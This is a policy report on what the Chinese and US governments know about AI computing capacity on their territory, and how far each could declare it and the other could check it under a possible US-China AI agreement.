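# Compute transparency in China and the United States: who could declare, who could check, and what that means for a deal

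## What is a compute declaration, and why would the US and China exchange one?

A compute declaration is a formal statement from one state to another about the computing capacity it has for artificial intelligence (AI). It could cover how much capacity there is, where it is, who holds it and what they use it for. The closest precedent comes from nuclear arms control, in which the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they kept their weapons. Today the United States and China have the most reason to consider such an exchange, because their companies build most of the world's leading AI models. China's government runs a national platform that counts and connects much of the country's AI computing capacity. In the United States, a few private companies hold most of a much larger stock, and the federal government keeps no comprehensive registry of it. China's government might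 therefore find it easier to compile a declaration, but how much a government knows about its country's capacity is a separate question from how much anyone else can confirm.

### How to count it

AI compute is the processing capacity of the specialized chips that companies and governments use to train and run AI models. Engineers measure it in arithmetic operations per second. The speed depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. FP16, a 16-bit format, is fairly imprecise but fast, which suits AI. One PFLOPS is a thousand trillion FP16 operations per second, and one EFLOPS is a million trillion. China's official figures use these units. Western analysts more often count in H100-equivalents, named after a chip that Nvidia, the dominant American designer of AI chips, released in 2022. One H100 has a peak speed of just under one PFLOPS at FP16, so a data center with 20 EFLOPS has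 about as much compute as 20,000 H100s.

The conversion leaves out some things that negotiators would care about. It uses peak speed, and no data center keeps all its chips at peak all day. Two sites with the same rating can do very different amounts of useful work, depending on the chips' memory, the links between them and how long they sit idle. The total also depends on the number format. An H100 does roughly twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a state that didn't have to name the format could roughly double its total by counting 8-bit operations instead of 16-bit ones.

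### From one number to everything

If the two governments agreed on a unit, the least either could declare would be a single figure for its total capacity. A rival could learn from that figure roughly how far ahead or behind it is, which outside analysts already try to estimate. A list of sites reveals more, because an adversary could target them. Naming each site's owner shows which companies or ministries have real capacity, and therefore which ones are worth sanctioning, hacking or recruiting from. A record of what the chips were doing reveals the most, because it leads to the AI models themselves.

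Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by researchers at the American policy institute RAND and elsewhere, divide this list into ownership of compute, which covers the first three items, and use of compute. Under their scheme, companies that own or use large amounts of compute would have to report both. They suggest a registry of AI chips as one possible format for declaring ownership. They say the declaration need not list every chip, though a full list makes checking easier. A declaration of use would contain far more: model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), training and usage data, training code, and information on how hard the hardware was working.

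Baker and colleagues treat use as the more sensitive half because weights and algorithms are valuable in themselves. Anyone who obtains them gains an immediate economic benefit, and perhaps eventually a strategic one. Knowing where a rival's data centers are does not help anyone build a better model. Baker and colleagues accept that an adversary could use ownership declarations to choose military targets. They answer that the same danger did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from sharing the locations of their nuclear weapon bases, and that deterrence and physical shielding would lower the risk. The precedent is only partly reassuring, because a nuclear base holds part of the arsenal that deters an attack on it, while a commercial data center is protected by little more than a fence. The ranking within the ownership half is also debatable. A general would probably guard the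 sites more closely than the owners' names, while a company that rents out computing power might guard its customers' names more closely than its sites.

Two governments could exchange paper lists of owners and sites now, but for declarations of use, Baker and colleagues want technology that lets a state prove its compliance without revealing the models. One candidate is Confidential Computing, a security feature in some AI chips. Both parties agree in advance on a program, and each supplies encrypted data. The chip runs the program and outputs only a small result, such as "pass" or "fail". Baker and colleagues judged in 2025 that attackers could probably break the existing versions, and that engineers had yet to build or stress-test many of the other tools.

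### Accurate and complete

The other side has to check any declaration for accuracy and completeness. A declaration is accurate if each site exists, holds the chips listed for it, and is run by the named owner. It is complete if nothing large is missing. Baker and colleagues point out that missing compute can be in a separate, unreported building or in an extra hall inside a data center that the state did report. If the declaration covers use, a state could also report a cluster honestly and then run unreported work on it.

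"Large" needs a definition, because without one the completeness check would never end. Baker and colleagues set the threshold at thousands of high-end chips under one entity's control, even when the chips are spread over many locations. They add that a much higher threshold, in the hundreds of thousands, might be more practical, because the biggest AI projects were already near that scale in early 2025. Omissions below the threshold can add up to something above it, so they propose leaving a margin, for example by setting the threshold for each separate check at half the size of the violation that the whole system should catch.

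Completeness is usually harder to check than accuracy. An inspector or a satellite can check accuracy by starting from the addresses the state has declared, but checking completeness means searching the whole country, and perhaps other countries where its companies rent space. A good accuracy check can't make up for a poor completeness check, since a cheat will choose the violation least likely to be caught. Suppose inspectors would catch a false count at a declared site nine times in ten, but a hidden site only three times in ten. A government that wanted to cheat would report every declared site truthfully and build a hidden one, and the chance of catching it would be three in ten, however well the inspectors counted. Baker and colleagues call this the "weak link" of a verification system, but note that a cheat might also mix several small violations.

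### What a government knows and what a rival can check

Both checks look different from inside a country and from outside it. If a data center with 10,000 AI chips in western China reports its capacity to the national platform, an official in Beijing can look the figure up. An American official may have a satellite photograph of the building, but it doesn't show what is in the racks, and the official would have to take the Chinese government's word for the platform's entry. In this case, domestic visibility (what a government itself knows) is high, but outside checkability (how far another state can test a claim against evidence that the declaring state doesn't control) is low.

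If the same building were in Texas and belonged to a publicly traded company, the company would have described the project to investors, the county would have a building permit on file, and a local newspaper would have written about the power supply. A Chinese analyst could read all of that even if no federal office had the building on a list. Real cases in both countries are messier, but the example shows why a government with an excellent database might still make a declaration that nobody believes, while foreigners might already have counted much of the compute in a country whose government has no database.

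A declaration needs some domestic visibility and some outside checkability. Domestic visibility limits what a government can honestly declare, because it can't report compute it doesn't know about. If private owners hold that information, the government must first get it from them. Baker and colleagues allow for this, since in their scheme the party that has to prove its compliance can be a government that imposes duties on companies in its territory. Outside checkability then determines how much the other side can rely on the declaration. Whether American law would let foreign inspectors into a private building to make the declaration easier to check is a separate question.

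### Why rivals would bother

The main argument for an exchange is that neither state will limit itself without knowing what the other is doing. A state that holds back alone may lose ground and still face the danger it feared from abroad. If the two governments agreed to test powerful models before wide release, or to halt work on a model that proved too dangerous, each would want to know that the other had no large cluster outside the agreement. Compute is more convenient to count for this purpose than other inputs to AI. Baker and colleagues note that electricity has too many other uses, and that stored data and algorithms take up too little space to find.

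The two countries also have more ordinary reasons to exchange declarations. A government that overestimates its rival's computing capacity may race harder than it needs to, and an honest total could correct the mistake. Trade is another reason, because the United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China and other countries, which blocks harmless buyers along with military ones. Baker and colleagues argue that if sellers could verify how customers used exported chips, narrower rules might replace broad bans and American companies could earn more. China's incentive would presumably be better access to the chips.

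However, a declaration gives a competitor useful information, and limits on AI have little support in either capital. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that lawmakers in both countries seemed to be backing away from stricter rules for fear of falling behind. They also noted that shocks such as the Cuban Missile Crisis led enemies to cooperate deeply and fairly quickly. If it takes a shock to bring about an exchange, the two governments would have to prepare their first declarations in a hurry, using whatever records they had at the time.

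### Where the talks stand

The word "transparency" entered the official talks in September 2026. On September 20, after meeting Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters that "moving from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers was very important. According to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026), he was describing an American proposal for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. He did not mention chips or data centers. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the Chinese commerce ministry later described that round as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, which also cover tariffs.

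President Donald Trump had modest expectations for his Washington summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping. On September 24, he said of AI that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and that China's position was the same (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026, citing Bloomberg). The two governments nevertheless agreed to set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due in November, and a communication channel for incidents, according to the texts quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American text uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text uses "AI". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what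 each side would tell the other.

China's foreign ministry said on September 28 that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026).

Bessent gave the fullest public account of the dialogue's content on November 10, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. The incident channel would let them alert each other directly. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*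 (2026) pointed out that he did not promise to slow AI development. In September, China's foreign ministry had also dismissed calls for a slowdown.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control. Trump told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of their meeting describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Yet in an NBC interview the same day, Trump said that he and Xi both favored "minimum guardrails" but had not gone into what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails"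 for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

Neither the September texts, as ChinaTechNews quotes them, nor these accounts of the November speech and summit contain a proposal for compute declarations. Bessent's remark about transparency comes closest, but he tied it to incidents. An incident channel carries news of events, while a declaration is a standing inventory. Two governments can also share testing methods without either learning how many chips the other has. Compute does come up between the US and China as an export dispute. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US government announced further limits on Chinese access to advanced AI chips from Nvidia and other American companies. The leaders left that dispute unresolved, and their next meeting should be at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even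 as trade, tech disputes linger*.

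## What does the Chinese government know about compute on its territory?

If Beijing agreed to exchange declarations, its officials could draw on extensive existing records. At the end of March 2026, China had 1.88 million PFLOPS of AI compute (officially "intelligent computing capacity"), roughly equal to 1.9 million H100s at peak speed. A national platform had connected 1.37 million PFLOPS of it, or about 72%, according to CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster's English-language channel. Several government bodies compile these records from company reports, live data feeds, permits and energy checks. They know much more about where the capacity is and who runs it than about what it is used for.

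### Two ministries, two systems

In December 2023, five Chinese agencies issued a plan to speed up a "national integrated computing power network". They included the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the government's planning body, and the National Data Administration, a young agency under it, as Xinhua's *China accelerates building of national computing power network* (2023) reported. The network would link data centers so that a user in one province could run work on idle chips in another. The plan extended "East Data, West Computing", a project that steers data centers toward eight regional hubs, some of them in western provinces with plenty of land and energy. The agencies also had to ensure that the hubs supplied most of the country's computing power by 2025, according to South China Morning Post's *China aims to bring mega computing network online by next year*.

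The network needed a registry of where chips are and how busy they are so that it could send work to idle ones. Engineers at Pengcheng Laboratory, a state research institute in Shenzhen, run a test version of the national monitoring and scheduling platform. *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network* (Wang and Wu, 2026) describes a screen there that shows live data on computing resources across the country, including the ten main data center clusters in the eight hubs and some capacity elsewhere. Deng Qing, a director at the laboratory, told Wang and Wu that monitoring has to come before scheduling because the country's chips differ so much in design.

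The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which regulates telecom and much of the technology industry, has built a second system. It led a separate 2023 program with yearly targets, the *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*, and has its own platform with provincial branches. The first ten provinces connected their branches in August 2025, and the organizers hoped to have all 31 connected by 2028 (Zhu, 2025, *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform*). MIIT has since set a faster schedule for monitoring. In January 2026 it told provincial governments and "key" computing companies to have automated monitoring in place across all 31 provinces by the end of the year, according to a state television report (王 and 孙, 2026, *工业和信息化部:全面开展算力态势感知自动化监测工作*).

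The two systems overlap, so a company may report the same chips twice, and the agencies' totals may differ. In spring 2025, the NDRC, MIIT and the National Data Administration ordered a joint national survey of compute, a few months after MIIT ran its own registration round, so presumably none of them already had a complete list.

### What companies have to report

MIIT's registration round had a low threshold. In January 2025, Shanghai's industry regulator gave companies a week to register every compute center with more than 100 standard racks (Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, *上海市经济信息化委关于开展2024年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知*, 2025). A standard rack is 2.5 kilowatts, so the threshold was 250 kilowatts, enough to run about 200 H100s. Baker and colleagues would start worrying about undeclared clusters at thousands of chips, and any single building with that many should already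 be in MIIT's register.

The joint survey asked companies for more information, covering every site that they had built, were building or planned to build as of midnight on March 31, 2025. For each site, they had to report investment, racks and how full they were, the number of chips, and the share of those chips that came from Chinese makers. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's instructions, *上海市经济和信息化委员会关于开展本市算力摸底工作的通知* (2025), made each company mainly responsible for its figures and normally ruled out later corrections. Companies had five days to answer. The commission also banned them from leaking or selling the survey data, so a foreign analyst could not expect to get the figures from them.

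Live connections can provide far more detail than a survey. Xiamen, a city in southeast China, issued a technical manual in November 2025 for companies connecting to its local platform, 厦门市算力调度服务平台 (2025). Each operator must send a daily file listing every AI chip's ID, brand, model, speed and server. The operator also names its customers, gives their company registration codes, and reports how much compute each one used that day, split between Nvidia and Chinese chips. Another table shows how heavily each customer used the hardware each hour. Operators also upload the rental contracts, with prices and dates.

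On the contract form, the operator records the customer's purpose by choosing from 13 codes, such as smart transport, smart agriculture and smart tourism. None of the codes is for training a large AI model, the use negotiators would most want to know about. A separate description box might mention training, but only if someone chose to include it. Xiamen's manual is a city document, and the national platform may collect much less.

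National officials are still working out what every center should send. The national committee for data standards consulted on seven technical documents in mid-2025, including one on the monitoring interface, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2025). In January 2026 the authorities opened 12 national standards projects, on topics including monitoring, scheduling, measurement and billing. *China's National Integrated Computing Network Framework Takes Shape with Draft Standards* (2026), from SESEC, an office that follows Chinese standards, warned European companies that they would have to comply to enter the market. That may overstate the drafts' legal force, since the Z in their project numbers marks guidance documents, which are not mandatory. If operators do follow them, Beijing will be able to combine data from different provinces without first converting between formats.

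### Is connection compulsory?

Chinese companies have little choice about being counted. Regulators issued the registration and survey orders, and neither of Shanghai's notices offers a way to opt out. The survey notice threatens to hold companies accountable but doesn't name a penalty. Companies have more freedom to decide whether a public platform can send work to their chips.

In June 2026, two Shanghai agencies invited companies to become "computing ecosystem partners" (Shanghai Municipal Data Bureau and Shanghai Communications Administration, *上海市数据局、上海市通信管理局关于征集第一批算力生态合作伙伴的通知*, 2026). Companies applying as suppliers had to promise to connect their capacity to the city's platforms, report the type and scale of their compute, and provide a stable service, normally for at least a year. Experts would review the applications. The agencies offered introductions to customers and, for partners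 that delivered results, possible policy or financial support. They would not have needed to advertise for suppliers or offer these incentives if they could have ordered every data center in Shanghai to join. They cited the December 2023 plan as a basis for the call, so at least in Shanghai, officials were carrying out the national policy by invitation.

MIIT's plan for linking up the country's compute, *算力互联互通行动计划*, takes a similar approach. Its guiding principle is "market-led, government-promoted", and its targets apply to "public" compute, which appears to mean capacity that providers offer to outside customers. MIIT wanted the leading companies to link their public compute by 2026, and almost all public compute in the country to be linked by 2028. These targets seem to exclude the chips that a company keeps for training its own models, and the largest AI developers probably have many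 of them.

Automated monitoring falls somewhere in between. MIIT has directed provinces and key companies to take part, but a company can send load readings without giving up control of its machines. Beijing therefore needs much less cooperation to monitor a data center than to schedule its work, and a declaration requires only monitoring.

### Permits, power and inspections

A company that ignored every compute survey would still need a building and a lot of electricity. Since January 2025, applicants to build new AI compute centers in Shanghai have had to work from a construction guide that covers siting, scale, chips and systems, energy saving and later monitoring. Their plans must say what the center is for and whom it will serve, according to Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于印发《上海市智算中心建设导则（2025年版）》的通知* (2025). Officials can therefore learn about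 a project before its chips arrive, although its customers and hardware may change afterward.

Energy regulators check large sites once they are running. In August 2026 Shanghai told operators to report on their energy use by September 11, said it would choose sites for on-site inspection after reviewing the reports, and warned them not to hide or invent data. The order is Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织开展2026年度工业节能监察工作的通知* (2026). Its annex lists 94 computing facilities with more than 800 standard racks, each with its owner. A facility at that threshold has about 2 megawatts of power, enough for some 1,600 H100s. The three state telecom operators, China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom, own 28 of the 94. The private data center company GDS, the internet companies Tencent and Alibaba, and the AI company SenseTime own some of the others.

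The city published this list, so American analysts can read it too. But it was made for energy inspections and doesn't show how many AI chips each building holds. A few names suggest AI use, such as SenseTime's "artificial intelligence computing center", but many of the other buildings could be ordinary data centers full of web servers. To find the AI clusters, an official would have to match the buildings against MIIT's register or the 2025 survey.

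The same limit applies to electricity figures. Computing facilities used about 170 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, roughly 1.6% of the country's consumption, according to China Electronics News (2026). That is an average draw of about 19 gigawatts for AI and all other computing combined. Electricity data could lead officials to a large unregistered site, but they would still have to go inside to see what it was for.

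Provinces also keep records. Jiangsu, on the east coast, had 284 working data centers at the end of 2025, with 65.5 EFLOPS of AI compute, about 4% of the national total, according to the Jiangsu provincial government's *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026).

### How much does Beijing plan?

The national platform grew quickly in early 2026. At the end of December 2025 it could monitor 857,000 PFLOPS, according to the Xinhua report *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB* (高, 2025). That was 54% of the 1.59 million PFLOPS that the National Data Administration later gave as the year-end national total. Over the next three months, the capacity connected to the platform rose by about 510,000 PFLOPS, while the national total rose by only about 290,000. If officials used the same definitions for both dates, at least 220,000 PFLOPS of the increase must have come from connecting older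 capacity.

At the end of 2025 the platform monitored 1,129 facilities but could assign work to only 110,000 PFLOPS, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), which drew on the National Data Administration's annual report. That is about 7% of the total. The figure measures how much compute the platform could send work to, not how much work it actually sent.

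Some of the obstacles are technical. *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026), by CAICT, a research academy under MIIT, cites the mixture of chip types across regions, slow network links, and a mismatch between the compute on offer and the compute customers want. Software written for one maker's chips often needs rewriting before it runs well on another's. Tang Daosheng, who heads Tencent's cloud business, told 杨 (2026), in *算力网系统远比想象复杂*, that matching different kinds of work to the right chips and storage was a very complex optimization problem because distance to the data also matters.

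Fang Lei, whose company DataCanvas sells computing power, told the same newspaper that customers, rather than suppliers or officials, should do the matching by combining capacity from several clouds, since customers care most about the cost. He thinks the state should build the fast network on which they can trade. The NDRC describes its own role similarly. In June 2026 its spokesperson Li Chao said that market forces would play the decisive role in building the network, while the commission would coordinate and "provide policy guidance", according to *China to accelerate construction of computing power network* (Zhang, 2026).

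Spending decisions support this official statement, though statements of this kind deserve some skepticism. Tencent invested 79.2 billion yuan in 2025, less than planned because it could not buy enough AI chips, then spent 31.9 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026, well above the 2025 quarterly average. Tencent is a private company deciding about its own hardware. Shanghai's list also shows that state ownership is not the same as central planning. China Telecom is state-owned, but it is a listed company with its own customers and competes with two other state operators.

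Planners have more influence over where data centers go. More than 80% of China's AI compute is in the eight hubs, but planning explains only part of that share, because the hubs include the regions around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, where companies would have built many data centers anyway. Local governments are also setting targets. Chongqing, a large city in the southwest, wants 100,000 PFLOPS of schedulable AI compute by 2027 and expects companies to take part on market terms, according to the municipal government's *重庆市人民政府办公厅关于印发《重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案》的通知* (2026). The target is nearly as much as the national platform could schedule at the end of 2025.

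China's use of compute is therefore better described as centrally monitored than centrally planned. A growing share is monitored live, but companies and local governments make most of the decisions.

### What Beijing could declare

The Chinese government could probably use its own files to produce a national compute total and a list of the larger sites and their operators within weeks. For many sites it could add the number of chips and the share made in China, and for sites on the national platform it could also report how heavily they were used. This would cover most of what Baker and colleagues mean by a declaration of ownership.

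Parts of the list would be out of date. China's AI compute grew 2.5-fold in the year to March 2026, so about 60% of what existed by then had come online after the survey's cutoff date, although the survey would have caught some of it as planned or half-built. The government would have to repeat the survey, or rely on MIIT's automated monitoring if that is ready on time. It would most need new reports on the 28% of capacity (about 510,000 PFLOPS, or roughly half a million H100-equivalents) that the national platform had not connected in March 2026. Officials know this capacity exists, because they include it in the total, but they can't see through the platform how it is being used.

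Chips that companies have concealed from the authorities would not appear in any of these files. Military and intelligence agencies presumably keep their own records, and the NDRC would need the leadership's approval to include them. A declaration limited to Chinese territory would also leave out the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Declaring what the chips are used for would take much more work. Regulators had completed filings for 748 generative AI services by the end of 2025, so they know which companies offer AI products to the public. The surveys and platform data described here do not connect those products to the clusters that trained them. A city with a system like Xiamen's could tell Beijing that a company had kept a particular set of chips at 85% load for a month, but officials would have to ask the company whether it was training a new model or answering customers'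 questions.

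## What does the US government know about compute held by private companies?

If Washington agreed to the same exchange, its officials would start with much less information. They could estimate how much electricity American data centers use, and they have records of some of the AI chips that left the country. But they would have to ask a data center's owner to find out how many chips are inside. In 2024 the Commerce Department was preparing to ask the largest owners every three months. President Trump revoked the order behind that plan in January 2025, and most of the reporting that federal agencies have proposed since then concerns electricity.

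### Owners, tenants and places

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimates that the five companies known as hyperscalers for the size of their data center fleets (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That implies a world total of about 20 million, of which the five hyperscalers own roughly 14 million. Chinese customers together held just over 5% of the world total, not counting smuggled chips. Epoch AI converts chips to H100-equivalents by their 8-bit speed, so its figures aren't exactly comparable with China's FP16 totals.

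The estimates of private companies' compute draw on analysts' research, capital spending and company filings, which a foreign government can use as easily as the US government can. The estimates did not require any company to report its chips to the US government.

Many of these chips are used by companies other than their owners. All of the five except Meta are major cloud companies. OpenAI gets most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, while Anthropic relies on Google and Amazon. A list of owners would therefore leave out two of the leading AI developers unless it also named the largest customers.

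The 71% doesn't show how much compute is in the United States either, because Epoch AI counts chips by owner rather than location. American hyperscalers are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026). The share also leaves out American owners other than the five, such as CoreWeave and the AI developer xAI.

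Negotiators would have to decide which of these chips belong in a declaration. Suppose a Chinese company rents chips in a Malaysian data center that belongs to an American company. If both governments declared only what was in their own territory, neither would report that site. If they declared what their companies owned, the United States would report it, even though a Chinese company was using it.

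### The reporting duty that ended in 2025

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, came closest to creating a federal compute registry. Under it, anyone who acquired or possessed a very large computing cluster had to tell the Commerce Department that it existed, where it was and how much computing power it had. Companies developing the most powerful AI models had to report on their training, their security measures, who held the model weights, and the results of safety tests. Together, these requirements covered most of what a declaration of ownership would include and part of what a declaration of use would include.

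The thresholds were high. The order covered clusters in a single data center with a peak speed above 10²⁰ operations per second (100 EFLOPS), or about 100,000 H100s at FP16. The order didn't specify the number format, so an official could have lowered the threshold to about 50,000 H100s by counting 8-bit operations. The order also covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which would take a cluster at the threshold about 12 days running nonstop at peak speed. A company could have owned several clusters of 40,000 H100s without reporting any of them, although Baker and colleagues' strictest threshold would count each one as large.

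In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly and have them also cover companies' plans for the following six months. The department had already run a pilot survey and thought no more than 15 companies were above the thresholds. It had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

Under Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, developers may voluntarily give the government their most powerful models for a cybersecurity review up to 30 days before release (King & Spalding, *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, 2026). The testing covers models, so a company can take part without disclosing how many chips it has. Any data from the 2024 pilot survey would be badly out of date by now.

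### Foreign customers and exported chips

The Commerce Department also tried to find out who rents American compute. In January 2024 it proposed a "know-your-customer" rule, like the one banks follow, that would have required cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The rule would not have covered American customers or counted chips. The department had not put it into force by May 2026, when Tan described the cloud as a largely unregulated channel through which Chinese companies could legally rent advanced chips, including chips inside the United States.

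Intelligence agencies can see some of this activity. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad. Cloud providers generally say they don't monitor what customers run, but Tan points out that they are technically able to. These powers could help an agency learn how one Chinese company was using its rented chips, but they would not produce a count of the chips in the United States, most of which presumably serve American customers.

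The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews applications to send advanced chips to countries that need a license, so it knows what sellers asked to ship and to whom. But a sale to an American company for use inside the United States is not an export, as Tan notes, and BIS's powers don't cover it. If Nvidia sells 50,000 chips to Microsoft for a data center in Texas, neither company has to apply for a license. So BIS may know more about a small shipment to the Middle East than about the largest clusters in the United States.

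Biden's AI Diffusion Rule would have extended some of these controls, but the Trump administration suspended it before it took effect. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill the House had passed by May 2026, would treat remote access to chips as an export. BIS could then make cloud providers check their customers, including those using data centers in the United States. An earlier version of the bill stalled in the Senate.

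### What the electricity data can show

The main federal effort in 2026 came from the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the Energy Department. In March it began three pilot surveys, in Texas, Washington state, and the area around Washington, DC. It identified 196 companies with data centers in those areas and wanted each to report on at least one site (EIA, 2026). The questions covered electricity, cooling, the site and its servers.

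Answering was voluntary because the agency's clearance for the pilots did not allow it to compel replies. In an April letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, EIA (2026) promised to finish a second round in at least three more states by September 30 and said it planned a mandatory national survey afterward. In *Information Is Power*, a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Maksimov objected that the national survey was only a stated intention, which a new administrator or a budget cut could undo. She wanted Congress to require the survey and to make AI data centers report training separately from inference (answering users' requests).

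On November 27, the agency proposed an annual survey of every data center with at least one megawatt of computing equipment, enough for about 800 H100s. That threshold is four times the one in Shanghai's registration round, but it is still low enough to cover any site with thousands of AI chips. The agency expects 1,400 respondents to spend about nine hours each on the form, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). Comments close on January 26, 2027, and the White House budget office must then approve the form before the survey can run later that year. The notice doesn't list the questions or make clear whether companies would have to answer.

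Even a complete survey might not help negotiators much. The agency would publish only totals, because a 2018 law protects the confidentiality of federal statistics. The law also allows individual replies to be used only for statistical purposes, so the State Department could not use them to compile a list of sites unless the companies consented.

Until the survey runs, the national total is an estimate. Data centers used about 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4% of US electricity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026), which took the figure from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The laboratory's researchers model electricity use instead of adding up meter readings, and their latest update, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), starts from equipment shipments and estimates how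 much power each device uses. Officials therefore can't use the electricity total to check the number of machines, because the total is itself based on an estimate of that number.

Better figures on electricity sales to data centers are coming. On December 3 Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026). Utilities will have to report their sales to data centers separately, as Edwards (2026) explained in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* before the final vote. These figures won't include the power that data centers generate for themselves.

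Grid regulators want information about individual sites because data centers can disturb the grid. Maksimov describes an incident in Virginia in which 60 data centers disconnected at once, leaving so much surplus electricity that operators had to cut power plant output quickly. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has approved a plan that makes utilities report customers of 50 megawatts or more to a register of large loads. It applies in PJM, the grid that serves much of the eastern United States, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). A 50-megawatt site could hold up to 40,000 H100s, but as in China, you can't tell from the power figure alone whether it does.

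A few states also collect facility data. A 2025 Texas law requires new customers who want 75 megawatts or more to tell the utility about their backup generators and certain duplicate requests for power, but not about their chips.

### The bills in Congress

Senators proposed stricter disclosure in 2026, again mostly about energy and water. Senator Richard Durbin's *Data Center Water and Energy Transparency Act of 2026* would cover data centers with a peak demand of at least 25 megawatts, enough to power up to 20,000 H100s. Operators would report to their state, which would pass only anonymous totals to the federal government. Federal agencies would see reports on individual sites only from states without their own reporting programs.

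Senator Mark Warner's data center bill uses the same 25-megawatt threshold, but operators would report to federal agencies, which would publish the information every year. The bill would override confidentiality agreements, and a company that knowingly failed to report could face fines of up to $100,000 a day. A separate part denies a tax break to many "AI data centers", defined as sites that have at least one graphics processor and where AI accounts for at least 20% of use. Companies would then have to work out AI's share of a site's use, but King & Spalding point out that the bill doesn't explain how to calculate it.

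Another Warner bill would create a public register of the most powerful AI models and give the National Security Agency access to each one at least 21 days before release. The government would learn which models exist, but not which clusters trained them. The law firm judged in July that Warner's bills were unlikely to pass in their current form before the session ended. Any bill not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

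### A registry with few filers

The US government has few records of the compute that private companies hold, but it could fill the largest gap quickly. A US registry could begin with the five hyperscalers, whereas China's platform monitors more than 1,100 facilities. The Commerce Department's 2024 estimate suggests that about 15 filers would have covered every cluster above its thresholds at the time. These companies presumably know where their chips are, since they maintain them, depreciate them and bill customers for their use.

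There are many more buildings than owners. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) compiles data on 403 large sites operating in 2024 and 2025. But the owners could report all their sites at once, including those abroad, which a register of sites in the US would miss. Officials would have to decide who files when one company owns the building and another owns the chips, or they might count the same cluster twice.

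When only a few companies file, the accuracy of each report matters more. If Google left out a tenth of its chips, the registry would be short by half a million H100-equivalents, roughly as much as all the Chinese capacity that the national platform had not connected in March 2026. Officials could check most companies' reports against Nvidia's sales records. That would work less well for Google, because chips it designed itself make up almost 4 million of its 5 million H100-equivalents. The factories that make those chips would be a better source.

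### What the law would have to allow

The EIA probably doesn't need a new law to collect data on data centers' electricity use, because a 1974 statute lets it demand information from major energy users. Following the required procedure is harder. In early 2024 the agency used an emergency process to make cryptocurrency miners report their power use. A mining company and a trade group sued because the agency had skipped the normal public comment period. The EIA withdrew the survey and agreed to destroy the responses, which may explain why it is moving more slowly with data centers.

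Chips are further from the purpose of an energy statute. Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information about the country's industrial base. Trump or a successor could use it again without waiting for Congress. Critics argued that Congress had meant the act for defense supplies, not for permanent reporting by commercial AI companies, and a company could make that argument in court. A negotiating partner would notice that Congress has to renew the act periodically and that a president can revoke an order in a day.

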